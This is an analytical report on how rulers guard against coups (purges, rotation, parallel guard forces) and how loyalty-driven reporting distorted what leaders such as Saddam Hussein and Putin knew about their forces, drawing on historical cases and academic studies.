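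### Stalin's purge of the Red Army

In June 1937 a secret Soviet court convicted Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other commanders of treason, and they were shot at once. In all, the purge killed three of the army's five marshals. Around 35,000 officers lost their posts in 1937 and 1938, though about a third later returned. The Soviet authorities cleared Tukhachevsky in 1957, so the plot used to justify the purge was almost certainly invented.

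Germany invaded in June 1941 and destroyed much of the Red Army within months. Historians disagree about how far the purge was to blame. Those who blame it most point to the loss of senior commanders and to survivors who had been promoted too fast and were afraid to act without orders. Others point out that the army roughly trebled in size between 1937 and 1941, which would have left any country short of trained officers. Stalin had also dismissed warnings of the attack and kept his border forces from preparing for it. The French army had not been purged, but it also collapsed when Germany attacked in 1940, within six weeks.

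The purge probably made the other problems worse. The Red Army was trebling in size and needed experienced officers to train the new ones, but Stalin had just removed thousands of them. Still, nobody can say how the army would have done in 1941 without the purge, and it later recovered under Stalin, so the defeats are poor evidence for any precise estimate of how much a purge weakens an army.

### China's purges since 2022

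On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced an investigation into Zhang Youxia, the country's highest-ranking general and a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. It accused him of violating the law and political discipline but gave no details. By March, according to Sudduth, Xi Jinping had removed five of the six generals who had served on the commission since 2022, as well as dozens of other senior military officials. Xi had promoted many of them himself.

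The official explanation for the purges is corruption, which Xi promised to root out of the army when he took power in 2012. Some evidence supports this. Earlier investigations concentrated on people in the jobs where bribes are most likely, buying weapons and deciding promotions, and rarely targeted operational commanders. In August 2024, for example, the authorities announced an investigation into a former head of the state company that builds China's military aircraft.

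The party doesn't publish its reasons for removals, so analysts who look for a political motive infer it from the pattern of removals. Sudduth says Xi's motive for removing Zhang, whom observers had regarded as a close ally, remains unclear. She points out that a general respected for his competence and combat experience becomes a risk if he stays in a powerful post for long, even if he has shown no sign of disloyalty. Corruption and political motive can both explain a removal, because where corruption is common, a ruler can bring genuine charges against many officers and choose which officers to pursue.

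Whatever the motive, the army has lost experience that is hard to replace. Zhang had served in the border conflict with Vietnam, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, who was purged with him, also had front-line experience. Sudduth expects that developing younger officers to replace them will take several years. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) predicts that the damage will show in the high command and in large joint operations, while line units should be able to fight much as before. Neither forecast has been tested in war.

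### Rotation

A ruler who doesn't want to dismiss a capable commander can move him before he becomes dangerous. To plot a coup, a commander has to know which of his officers would follow him and which would report him, and he can learn this only by working with them. If the ruler transfers him every year, he has to start over with officers he doesn't know. Rotation also works on officers who have shown no sign of disloyalty, whereas purging them would give them a reason to resist.

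But a commander needs much of the same knowledge to fight. He has to know which battalion is slow, which officers panic and whose reports he can trust. Suppose it takes six months to learn a brigade. If commanders stay for three years, the brigade spends a sixth of its time under someone who is still learning, but if they stay for one year, it spends half. The ruler could reduce the loss by moving the commander with his staff, but then the commander would keep part of his following.

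There is less evidence on rotation than on appointments and purges. Sudduth argues that frequent rotation stops officers and troops from forming the bonds they need to coordinate in battle, but she doesn't estimate the size of the effect. Transfers are also hard to interpret, because armies rotate officers to broaden their experience even where no one fears a coup. Baturo and Olar warn that researchers may lump purges together with reshuffles, and that it isn't always clear whether a move is a reward, a punishment or neither.

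The damage from rotation should be easier to repair than that from a purge. If the ruler stops moving his commanders, they can get to know their units within months, while an army that has lost its experienced generals may need years to train others. A ruler who fully trusts a commander does not need to rotate him. Atatürk's chief of the general staff, Fevzi Çakmak, held his post for 22 years. According to Ülgül and Demir, he was loyal, had no political ambitions and disapproved even of his men reading newspapers, in case they became interested in politics.

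### When patrons choose well

Choosing people through personal ties seems to have produced better captains in Britain's Royal Navy, although so far in this report it has looked like a way to gain loyalty at the expense of competence. In *Patronage for Productivity*, Voth and Xu (2019) assembled the records of 5,848 officers and 3,904 ships from 1690 to 1849. They used a genealogical database to identify officers related to either of the navy's two most senior leaders, the First Lord of the Admiralty and the Admiral of the Fleet.

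One study compared how officers fought before and after promotion to post-captain, the step that gave them command of much larger ships. Those who had a relative at the top of the navy when they were promoted went on to perform better than those who did not. Better ships do not explain the difference, which persisted after the relative left office. In 172 duels between single ships, where captains met their opponents largely by chance, the well-connected captains won markedly more often, mainly because fewer of their fights ended indecisively.

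Voth and Xu explain this with a trade-off between information and bias. An admiral can't judge any officer's ability perfectly, but he knows more about his nephew than about a stranger, including whether he is brave. He may also want to promote his nephew whatever his ability. The extra knowledge improves the admiral's choice if he cares mainly about winning, but not if he cares mainly about his family. Over the period, 49 different boards controlled the navy's promotions. As the theory predicts, relatives chosen by boards that promoted on merit did especially well, while those chosen by biased boards did worse. Promotions also became more merit-based and less biased during major wars.

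Some of the relatives may have been better sailors because they grew up in naval families, so inside knowledge may not be the whole explanation. Voth and Xu's later paper, *Legacy on Deck*, finds that the sons of naval officers captured a third more enemy ships than other officers, even when their patron had died.

An admiral also had little to fear from a talented nephew, who could not use his ship to overthrow the Admiralty. A dictator may know his cousin just as well, but use that knowledge to avoid appointing him if he is talented. Choosing through personal ties therefore lowers competence only when the patron knows little about the candidate beyond the tie itself, or values something else more than good performance, such as his family's income or his own safety.

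This condition also affects how to read the Chinese figures. Xi had watched some of his future generals at work for years, so part of the advantage Mattingly finds for officers with ties may reflect what leaders knew about their ability. That knowledge would be at least as useful in a foreign crisis as in a domestic one, but ties counted for more when the threat was domestic. This suggests that China's leaders were then also willing to give up some competence for loyalty.

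## Parallel guard forces

Appointments, purges and rotation change who commands the army, but they leave a single army whose officers could still act together. A ruler can also set up a parallel force, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a party militia. Researchers call this counterbalancing.

### How a second force stops a coup

When a ruler has a guard force as well as an army, plotters in the army have to win over the guard or defeat it. They can sound out army officers they already know, but officers of the two forces seldom meet, so an approach to the guard looks suspicious and may get back to the ruler. If the plotters say nothing to the guard, they have to guess which side it will take.

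The guard also tends to protect what plotters most need to capture, including the ruler. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) finds that coups between 1950 and 2017 were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader, and that a presidential guard made his capture less likely.

Plotters could promise to leave the guard alone if it stands aside, but its officers have little reason to believe them. Suppose a guard commander values his post at 1. If he resists, the coup has a 30 per cent chance of success and he loses 0.1 from the fighting, so he can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If he stands aside, the coup has an 80 per cent chance of success, and he can expect 0.2 + 0.8*r*, where *r* is the chance that the new rulers keep him on. He resists if *r* is below one half. The plotters may promise him a 90 per cent chance, but once in power they would have good reason to disband an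 armed rival that served their predecessor.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found that counterbalancing worked mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and much less by making it hard for the forces to plot together. In Gabon in 2019, for example, troops under the interior ministry played a crucial part in defeating a lieutenant's coup, according to Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement*.

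### Three guard forces

A guard force works only if army officers take it seriously. Quinlivan says it needs the same kinds of weapons as the army, a line to the ruler that bypasses the defence ministry, and soldiers who think they could face regular units.

The Saudi National Guard recruits from the tribes that stood by Ibn Saud, the kingdom's founder, when the Ikhwan rebelled in 1929. The Ikhwan were religious warriors who had fought for him, and they rebelled because he tried to stop their raids across the border. The regular army recruits heavily from the Hejaz, a western region he conquered. In the late 1990s the guard had three mechanised and five infantry brigades, while the army had three armoured, five mechanised and one airborne. The guard reported to a senior prince instead of the defence ministry and ran its own hospitals and housing for its men and their families.

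This arrangement protects the royal family from the army, but it gives one prince an army of his own. The future King Abdullah commanded the guard for decades, then passed it to his son Mutaib. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman removed Mutaib in November 2017, the same night he had dozens of other princes and businessmen arrested.

Ayatollah Khomeini founded Iran's Revolutionary Guards in 1979 because he distrusted the army he had inherited from the shah. The Guards' commander answers to the supreme leader, not to the elected president. They recruited believers in the revolution, many through the Basij, a volunteer militia that they came to control. They have their own ground troops, navy and air arm, as well as most of the country's ballistic missiles. One of their headquarters handles security in Tehran. Besides their state budget, they earn money from a large construction business, which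 gives their officers a further stake in the regime's survival.

President Putin created Rosgvardia, Russia's national guard, in 2016. He put the interior ministry's troops and riot police in a separate chain of command directly under himself and appointed Viktor Zolotov, his loyal former chief bodyguard, to lead them. One of Rosgvardia's divisions is based just outside Moscow. The force was large but had no tanks, so it would have had trouble stopping an armoured unit.

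### Fewer successful coups, but not fewer attempts

Earlier studies often looked at rulers who had built guard forces and stayed in power, which makes it hard to tell whether the guards were the reason. De Bruin also included rulers who fell, and drew on more than 2,200 sources (*6+1 Questions*, 2021). Her dataset covers 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 and records who commands each force, how the state staffs and equips it, and where it is stationed (*Mapping coercive institutions*, 2021).

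Coup attempts against rulers who counterbalanced were less likely to succeed, but these rulers did not face fewer attempts. In the year after a ruler created a new force, the odds of an attempt went up.

As an invented example, suppose a ruler faces a 4 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so his yearly risk of being overthrown is 2 per cent. A new guard force cuts the success rate to 30 per cent but doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year. His risk rises to 2.4 per cent that year and then falls to 1.2 per cent. A ruler who expects to stay in power for years can accept the temporary increase, but one already in trouble may be overthrown before the risk falls.

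Ghana's President Kwame Nkrumah was overthrown in this way in February 1966. *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (De Bruin 2020) recounts that he had been expanding his presidential guard and planned a national militia. Army officers resented the loss of money and recruits, and feared that he meant to abolish the army. While he was on a trip to Vietnam, a colonel moved troops towards the capital, and they quickly took the palace, the defence ministry and the radio station. The police commissioner then complained on behalf of the plotters that Nkrumah had given his guard the most modern weapons and neglected the army.

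The kind of force a ruler creates may affect the risk of a coup. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built up paramilitary police and stayed in power, while Modibo Keïta in Mali created a popular militia and was overthrown in 1968. In De Bruin's wider data, new militias and new intelligence services made a coup attempt more likely in the following year. New presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of her 2020 book. Ghana fits this pattern only in part, because Nkrumah's officers objected to the guard as well as the militia.

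Rulers who sense a coup coming may be more likely to create a new force, which could also explain the rise in attempts. The review says De Bruin admits that her data cannot rule this out. The Ghanaian officers' complaints are evidence that a new force can provoke a coup, but not that it usually does.

Other researchers, whose work Jin summarises, used different measures and got different results. Powell found in 2012 that the number of ground forces able to fight made no significant difference to coups, but that paramilitary forces made attempts rarer and less successful. Böhmelt and Pilster found in 2015 that the risk of a coup was lowest with two equally strong forces and rose again with more than two. Gutmann, a University of Hamburg researcher who reviewed De Bruin's book, agrees with her that counterbalancing does little to prevent attempts, but he would have liked to see whether her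 result on coup success also holds with the older measures.

In a study of coups in the Middle East and North Africa, Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that counterbalancing was more effective against elite officers than against lower-ranking combat officers. Higher social spending reduced the risk from the lower ranks. A guard force, like careful appointments at the top, therefore offers less protection against coups by lower-ranking officers.

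### When a failed coup becomes a civil war

If a guard force resists a coup and neither side wins quickly, the country has two armies fighting each other. About a quarter of civil wars begin with a split in the security forces after a failed coup, according to De Bruin. She argues that this is most likely where several independent forces are stationed near the centre of power, which is where a ruler wants his guard. She contrasts the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup of 1963 with its coup of 1965, which turned into a civil war.

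Most coup attempts do not escalate that far. In a study of 377 attempts between 1950 and 2017, De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood?*, found that coups against rulers who counterbalanced were no more violent than other coups. The two findings are compatible because a guard force may leave the usual death toll of a coup unchanged and still make a rare, much worse outcome more likely.

### What the army loses

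A guard force needs good soldiers and modern weapons, and a ruler often takes them from the army. Stevens even disarmed Sierra Leone's army while he built up his Internal Security Unit. A country with a guard force may still have capable troops, but its ruler is reluctant to send them far from the capital.

*Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* (Powell 2017) describes an example from Iraq under Nuri al-Maliki, prime minister from 2006 to 2014. Maliki took personal control of Iraq's special operations force and expanded it from about 4,500 to 10,000 men. In June 2014, as many as 30,000 regular soldiers reportedly fled from about 800 Islamic State fighters. That August, with the north still in danger and rumours of a coup spreading, Maliki deployed elite troops throughout Baghdad. The guard force was only part of the problem, because he had also replaced experienced commanders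 and intelligence officers with loyalists.

Powell tested the idea on authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011. Heavy coup-proofing was associated with a considerably higher likelihood of civil war when the risk of a coup was high, but not when it was low. This supports his view that much of the damage comes from keeping the best units at home. A ruler who feels safe, or who fears a foreign enemy more than his own officers, can send those units to the front, as Saddam Hussein eventually did with his Republican Guard.

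Two forces also need two supply systems. From 1982 to 1989, a period that included most of its war with Iraq, Iran had a ministry for the Revolutionary Guards as well as a defence ministry. The state was paying for two sets of purchasing offices, depots and training schools while it was short of weapons and spare parts.

Separate chains of command make it harder for the two forces to fight together. If a guard brigade needs the army's artillery, its commander may have to send the request up his own chain and wait for it to come down the army's. Iran's army and Revolutionary Guards often planned operations separately and quarrelled over tactics, because the Guards favoured massed infantry attacks that many army officers thought wasteful. Better liaison would have helped, but a ruler who wants the two forces to check each other has a reason to keep their officers apart.

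### Wagner's mutiny

The Wagner Group was a Russian mercenary company led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to Putin. It fought in Syria, Ukraine and several African countries, with state money and heavy weapons but outside the army's normal chain of command. Its main purpose was to fight abroad. But Putin also let Prigozhin publicly insult the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, for months, so Wagner put pressure on the army's leaders whether or not Putin intended it to.

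In June 2023 the government moved to end Wagner's independence. The Quincy Institute's *Putin* suggests that the mutiny may have been triggered by Putin's announcement on 14 June that Wagner would come under the defence ministry's full control. The Loop's *The downfall of Prigozhin* describes an order to disband all private military companies by 1 July. Either way, Prigozhin was about to lose control of Wagner. Here the parallel force itself rebelled to avoid being absorbed, unlike in De Bruin's Ghanaian case, where officers rebelled because they feared a guard force would replace them.

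On 24 June his men occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, in southern Russia, and a column set off for Moscow. Estimates of their number vary, but Chatham House's *Putin has limited options after the Prigozhin mutiny* (2023) puts it at around 10,000. They were reportedly 200 miles from the capital when Prigozhin turned them round, according to *Ukraine war* (German, 2023). The president of Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko, had brokered a deal under which Prigozhin would go into exile there and Russia would drop the charges against him.

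Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the army's leaders, not Putin. If that was true, his revolt was a mutiny rather than a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition.

The forces that should have stopped Prigozhin did little. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis, the defence ministry sent only aircraft against the column, and at least 12 pilots died. Rosgvardia units in the Rostov region took care to avoid Wagner. Chatham House concluded two days later that parts of the security services had colluded with Prigozhin, but their inaction doesn't prove it. Commanders may have been waiting for orders or for a winner to emerge, and lightly armed guardsmen had good reason to avoid a column with tanks. Zolotov later said that he kept his forces together to defend Moscow.

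Rosgvardia's conduct also fits De Bruin's explanation of why guards resist. Prigozhin was demanding the dismissal of Shoigu and Gerasimov, who did not command Rosgvardia, so its officers had less to lose if he succeeded than they would in an army coup.

Moscow afterwards dismantled Wagner as an independent force. The defence ministry signed contracts with many of Wagner's fighters and took over much of its business in Africa through a new body, the Africa Corps. Prigozhin and Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin, died when their plane crashed on 23 August. Two days later Putin ordered members of volunteer formations to swear allegiance to Russia. General Sergei Surovikin, who had been close to Wagner, lost command of the aerospace forces.

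Putin continued counterbalancing, however. Within weeks of the mutiny, Russia changed the law to let Rosgvardia have heavy weapons. Putin had removed a parallel force whose men were personally loyal to its leader and strengthened one led by his former bodyguard.

### Built for coups, protesters or foreign wars

Guard forces do more than guard against coups, and some may exist mainly for other reasons. Putin created Rosgvardia, which took over Russia's riot police, after mass protests in Moscow in 2011–12 and after protesters toppled Ukraine's president in 2014. Iran's Revolutionary Guards have put down demonstrations and armed allied militias abroad. The Saudi National Guard protects oil installations in the Eastern Province, which has a large Shiite population. *Risk mitigation, regimes security, and militias* (Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell 2017) also looks beyond coup-proofing to explain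 why governments in countries such as Thailand, India and Libya have armed irregular volunteers despite the risks.

The evidence that separate forces lead to more repression is weaker than their reputation suggests. In *Secret police organizations and state repression*, Mehrl and Choulis (2023) report that recent studies give only mixed support for the link, and they caution that militias and paramilitaries are different from secret police.

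A force's design is usually better evidence of its purpose than what the government says. Riot police must be spread across the country and have little use for tanks, whereas a force meant to stop a coup needs heavy weapons near the capital. By this test, Rosgvardia before 2023 was built more to control protesters than to stop mutinous soldiers, and the Saudi National Guard was built to do both. Iran's Revolutionary Guards have missiles and run foreign operations, which go well beyond what either task requires, but their separate command and their role in Tehran still make them a check on the army.

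Riot police hired to break up demonstrations also have a reason to resist a coup if they would lose their jobs under a military government. But the army's reaction may depend on what the force appears to be for. Officers have less to fear from a force plainly meant to control crowds than from a militia that could replace them, which may be why new militarised police did not raise the risk of a coup attempt in De Bruin's data.

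## How loyal subordinates distort what a leader knows

Guard forces, purges and rotation can stop a ruler's officers from overthrowing him. But he still relies on those officers to tell him how strong his army is and what his enemies are doing, and even one who would never join a plot may mislead him. Most subordinates who distort their reports only want to please the person who decides their future, unlike Egorov and Sonin's bribed vizier.

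### Prendergast's yes men

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explained how this can happen in a firm where employees have nothing worse to fear than lower pay. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives the basic model in plain words. With a military example, it runs roughly like this:

1. A superior needs to know a number, such as how many days a fortress can hold out. She has a rough estimate of her own.
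2. An officer can get a better estimate, and the harder he works at it, the smaller his error.
3. Nobody will ever learn the true number, so she can't reward him for being right. She rewards him for coming close to her own estimate, because an officer who has done the work will usually land nearer to it than one who has guessed.
4. The officer has some idea of what she thinks, so he moves his report towards it.

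How far he moves depends on how well he can read her. Suppose his own estimate typically misses the truth by *s* days and hers by *b* days, while his guess at her opinion typically misses by *g* days. If these errors are unrelated and he has nothing else to go on, the report that comes closest to her opinion on average gives his guess a weight of

(*s*² + *b*²) / (*s*² + *b*² + *g*²)

and his own estimate the rest. With invented errors of 3, 4 and 5 days, the weight is one half. An officer who thinks the fortress will hold for 10 days, and believes his superior expects 20, reports 15. If he knew her opinion exactly he would report 20, and she would learn nothing from him. If he had no idea of it he would report an honest 10. She can't simply correct for the shading, because she doesn't know what he took her opinion to be.

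A less able officer shades his report further toward his superior's opinion. If his estimates typically miss by 6 days instead of 3, he reports about 17 days, because his estimates are a worse guide to what she thinks. A ruler who picks mediocre officers to protect himself will therefore hear more of his own opinion back.

Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay. An employee on a flat wage works less hard but has no reason to distort his reports. A dictator can hardly do the same, because his subordinates' posts, and sometimes their lives, depend on his opinion of them. If the dictator also treats disagreement as a sign of disloyalty, he raises the reward for agreeing with him.

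The argument holds only if nobody ever learns the true number. A superior who will eventually find out can reward accuracy instead. Block (2001) objected in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* that markets provide this correction, because firms full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, and that the real problem lies in government. For a dictator's army, the equivalent test is a war, which may not come for years and may end his rule before he can learn from it.

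A group can also deceive itself without anyone lying. In Bénabou's (2013) model in *Groupthink*, people care now about how their future looks, so they choose how to interpret and remember news that is open to everyone. A ruler might get a yes-man to speak up by promising not to punish him, but the promise would be useless with an adviser who has talked himself into the ruler's view.

### Bad news in a long chain of command

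Small distortions add up as a report moves up the chain of command. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five layers passes on bad news 80% of the time. The news then reaches the top only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The ruler should then take little comfort from silence. If there is bad news half the time and he hears none, there is still a 40 per cent chance that something is wrong. A ruler who reads silence as good news will be overconfident even if nobody has told him anything false.

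The ruler can open a second route for news. A route with only two layers would deliver the news 64 per cent of the time, and the chance of the news arriving by at least one route would be about 76 per cent. This assumes that the routes fail independently. If the army and the secret police are both guessing what the ruler wants to hear, they will tend to keep quiet about the same things, and the combined chance will be lower.

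### What Saddam heard about his army

After the 2003 invasion, American investigators could question Saddam Hussein's ministers and generals and read his government's papers. Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray wrote the *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006) for the US military. It took two years and drew on dozens of interviews and many captured documents, according to *New Report Provides Insights into Saddam Hussein Regime*, an article from DVIDS, the military's news service. Charles Duelfer, a former UN weapons inspector, led a separate search for Iraq's banned weapons. His 2004 report includes *Regime Strategic Intent*, a long study of how Saddam governed, much of it based on interviews with prisoners.

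Tariq Aziz, a deputy prime minister, told Duelfer's team that the army had lied to Saddam about its readiness, which led him to badly overestimate his ability to deter an attack. Officers admitted that they had misled him because they feared for their lives. A Republican Guard division commander said that Saddam's son Qusay thought most of the generals were clowns and took no information seriously. "We pretended to have victory," he said, because a commander who told the truth would lose his head.

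Saddam Hussein's subordinates had reason to fear giving him bad news. In 1982, during the war with Iran, he asked for creative ideas on how to end it, and his health minister suggested that Saddam resign and return once there was peace. Saddam had him executed and sent the dismembered body to his wife. When investigators asked Ali Hasan al-Majid, one of Saddam's closest associates, how Saddam treated people who brought bad news, he replied, "I don't know," and they concluded that he had never seen anyone try it.

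Prendergast's mechanism is easy to see in the committee of four senior men who advised Saddam on foreign policy. Aziz, one of the four, said the others usually argued for whatever they thought Saddam wanted. Their chairman then reported the discussion to Saddam, also guessing at what he wanted to hear.

Saddam knew that his subordinates tended to lie. During the war with Iran he had visited units and asked pointed questions. By 1998 he was doing this much less, largely because he feared assassination, and so he lost his best check on what his officers told him. He said he had used a telephone only twice since 1990, to keep American aircraft from locating him, and a vice-president complained that it could take three days to reach him.

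He also encouraged subordinates to bypass their superiors and come to him directly, which brought him some information but also some bad ideas. In January 2000, a retired scientist used this route to win his support for a drone that the minister in charge of military industry opposed. The project produced only two prototypes.

By January 2003 Saddam thought his forces could hold off an invasion for at least a month and keep it away from Baghdad. The invaders brought down his government in less than three weeks, according to RAND (2007). Ten days into the war, Saddam had his secretary tell France and Russia that he would accept only an unconditional American withdrawal, because "Iraq is now winning". American tanks were then a hundred miles south of the capital, according to the Perspectives Project, quoted in Pakistan Link.

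Much of this testimony came from men in American custody, who had an incentive to blame the defeat on a tyrant nobody could contradict. Duelfer's team warned that many of them were worried about prosecution and shifted blame onto people who were dead or missing. Still, some officers admitted to having lied, which reflects badly on them, and several described the same fear independently.

The witnesses also suggest that Saddam's generals and his inner circle failed to correct him for different reasons. The head of military intelligence said that everybody except Saddam, his children and those closest to him secretly expected the Americans to occupy the country. *Saddam Only Ever Dreamt About WMDs* (Sieff, 2006) quotes the Perspectives Project's conclusion that Saddam and those around him believed almost everything their own propagandists put out. If both are right, the generals hid their views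 from Saddam, as Prendergast describes, while the inner circle shared his illusions, as Bénabou describes, and could not have corrected him even by being honest.

It is harder to say how much of this came from choosing loyal men. A general promoted on merit would have had the same reason to keep quiet as one promoted for loyalty once he had heard about the health minister. The Iraq Survey Group, Duelfer's organisation, found that Saddam also respected and used talent, but kept able men politically isolated. According to al-Majid, he never left an official whom Iraqis admired in the same post for more than three years.

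Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister who ran military industry, does seem to have given Saddam unwelcome news. In early 2002 Saddam ordered a missile with a range of 650 to 750 kilometres and wanted it within half a year. Huwaysh later told him that the design would reach only 550 kilometres and take three to five years. Saddam looked deeply disappointed, left the room and never raised the matter again. He had brought Huwaysh back after nine years out of favour to rescue a failing arms industry, and he gave him more freedom than his army commanders because running factories gave Huwaysh no means to overthrow him. This suggests that a ruler can get honest reports from able men in posts where he doesn't fear them, though the story comes from Huwaysh himself.

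### Commanders who could not talk to each other

Even an honest Iraqi general often had little accurate information to pass on. As American forces gathered on the border, Saddam still worried most about a coup, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Delusions*, an introduction to the Perspectives Project's findings. He organised the country's defence accordingly.

A press account that Weintraub (2006) reproduced lists some of the restrictions. Neighbouring Republican Guard divisions could not communicate with each other. The Fedayeen, a paramilitary force loyal to Saddam, did not share their plans with the regular army. No commander could move troops without permission from Baghdad, and officers defending the area around Baghdad's airport could not get precise maps of it, because the maps would have shown where Iraq's leaders were. The commander of the Second Republican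 Guard Corps told interviewers that the regime's spying affected how he made military decisions, starting with the way he held staff meetings.

An officer in this position can mislead his ruler without lying. If the division on his left has collapsed and he isn't allowed to call it, he will truthfully report that his own front is quiet. By the time headquarters has combined the separate reports, the enemy may have moved.

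These rules restricted able commanders as much as incompetent ones, so they did harm no matter whom Saddam appointed. His appointments added to the damage. According to the same press account, he gave the Special Republican Guard, which had to protect the capital, to a general whom many regarded as an incompetent drunkard, mainly because Saddam considered him loyal. A better general would also have lacked the maps but might have asked for them.

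### The weapons Iraq no longer had

Much of the deception about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons came from Saddam himself, so this is a poor example of loyal men deceiving their ruler. For years he let his generals think he had something in reserve, telling them to get on with their jobs because he had "something in his hand". In December 2002 he told them there were no such weapons, and morale fell quickly. In late March 2003 he caused more confusion by asking his ministers to resist for one week, after which he would take over. Several took this to mean he had a secret weapon, but he may have been thinking of an insurgency.

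Saddam Hussein had a strategic reason to be vague about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. When someone in the leadership suggested removing all doubt, he refused because doing so might encourage Israel to attack, according to an NZ Herald article from the Perspectives Project. The National Security Archive, which published his FBI interviews, notes that he thought ambiguity was necessary to Iraq's defence and that he remained concerned about Iran.

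The evidence that Saddam's scientists tricked him into believing he still had weapons is thin. In 2001 he did ask Huwaysh whether there were any programmes he didn't know about, and Huwaysh, who thought it might be a test, said there were none. But in the autumn of 2002 Saddam asked his ministers what inspectors could discover "when we have nothing", and he repeated the point to his generals that December. He seems to have known more about the weapons than most of the people around him. Even Huwaysh began to wonder whether Saddam was hiding something after hearing the American accusations.

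Fear did distort information passed down from Saddam to his subordinates. When he decided to cooperate with the inspectors, his vice-president had to spend three hours persuading military-industry staff that the new policy was real. They knew he had once wanted them to hide things, and the safe course was to keep hiding them. Factory managers went on obstructing inspectors in 2002 and 2003 because they thought Saddam would approve.

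In 2002 the United States intercepted a message in which two Republican Guard commanders discussed removing the words "nerve agents" from their wireless instructions. The Iraqi government was then ordering units to make sure they had nothing connected with banned weapons, and officers clearing out old references would have sent the same message. Foreigners understandably suspected concealment.

Foreign intelligence services, whose analysts had nothing to fear from Saddam, were also wrong about the weapons. A former American official quoted in The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* admitted that the CIA never understood Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran. The agency assumed that the buildings and trucks it couldn't enter held weapons, and it trusted defectors who told it what it wanted to hear. Duelfer had also expected to find more than he did, according to PBS (2004).

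The defectors resemble Prendergast's employees because they reported to people who couldn't check their stories and already had a view. A democracy can therefore create the same incentive without choosing anyone for loyalty. It is more likely to discover the mistake afterwards, but the United States did so only after it had fought the war, when it sent Duelfer to look.

Saddam's misreading of American intentions also has a simpler explanation than timid advisers. The National Interest's *Understanding Saddam* notes that the United States hardly hid its plans. Troops massed on the border, and newspapers printed leaks about the strategy. Saddam relied on his forces, the threat to burn his oil fields, and French and Russian diplomacy to protect him. Aziz said of the build-up, "It was right there on television," but Saddam thought a ground war would bring the Americans unacceptable losses.

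Experience had encouraged this belief. American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, and Saddam afterwards expected nothing worse from Western military pressure. Better reports about his own army might have made him less confident of surviving a war. But they would not have included the American president's decision to start one, and Saddam already had plenty of evidence of that decision.

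### What Russia's spies promised in Ukraine

Russia's plan for invading Ukraine in February 2022 relied heavily on agents already inside the country. In *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2023) describe how these agents were supposed to paralyse the Ukrainian government while Russian troops occupied the main cities. The army was then expected to meet only scattered resistance, which helps to explain why it set out with so little fuel and ammunition for a long war.

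In July 2021 the FSB, Russia's main security service, appears to have received orders to plan the occupation of Ukraine. It expanded the section responsible from about two dozen people to more than 200. Their job was to work out which Ukrainians Russia's intelligence services had already recruited and how to use them.

Many of these agents were unreliable. Some had thought they were working for a Ukrainian politician, not for Moscow, and others had only wanted money. A policeman who had sold an occasional document was much less willing to help once Russian tanks were heading for his city. Yet the spies had told their superiors that the network would actively support an invasion, according to the Washington Post report that RUSI reproduces in *Russia's spy operations have a major weakness* (2023).

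Watling and colleagues blame a habit of "overreporting one's successes and concealing weaknesses to superiors". Putin gives money and attention to whichever service seems to be doing most for his aims, so an intelligence chief who admits that his agents are weak may lose both to a rival. Competition between agencies, which Quinlivan thought kept them active as well as loyal, can also make them exaggerate. Former ministers and security chiefs of Ukraine's deposed president Viktor Yanukovych also lived in Moscow and had a clear motive to urge Putin on.

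Some unwelcome advice did reach Putin. Senior intelligence officials recommended waiting until the summer of 2022 because their agents had not yet created the political crisis that the plan required. According to the BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts*, the head of the foreign intelligence service personally asked Putin for more time, and Putin refused. This suggests that Putin was not surrounded only by yes-men. But asking for a delay is much safer than saying that the plan will never work, because it does not challenge the ruler's basic belief.

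Watling and colleagues think Russia's services had orders to prepare an occupation by a certain date, not to judge whether it was possible. They infer this mainly from Moscow's decision to go ahead regardless. Their evidence about the Russian side comes largely from Ukrainian intelligence officials and captured documents, and they call such material inherently fragmentary. It shows what the services prepared much better than what anyone told Putin in private.

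### Secrecy, old beliefs and errors that outsiders shared

The Russian plan also escaped criticism because hardly anybody saw it. A very small group drew it up, and even senior agents in Ukraine probably knew little of it. Any logistics officers who weren't told about the invasion couldn't have warned that it would run out of fuel. Many captured Russian soldiers said they learned only days or hours beforehand that they were going to war and not on an exercise. Prisoners have reason to claim ignorance, but the traffic jams and missing supplies of the first week fit their accounts.

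Any government keeps an attack secret, so a small circle of planners doesn't by itself show that the ruler distrusts his officers. Secrecy did little to help Russia surprise Ukraine, because Western intelligence services passed much of the plan to Ukraine and made parts of it public before the invasion. Foreign governments knew more about the plan than Russian officers outside the circle did. Loyalty explains this only to the extent that Putin chose the planners because he trusted them, and left out people who knew more about logistics or Ukraine.

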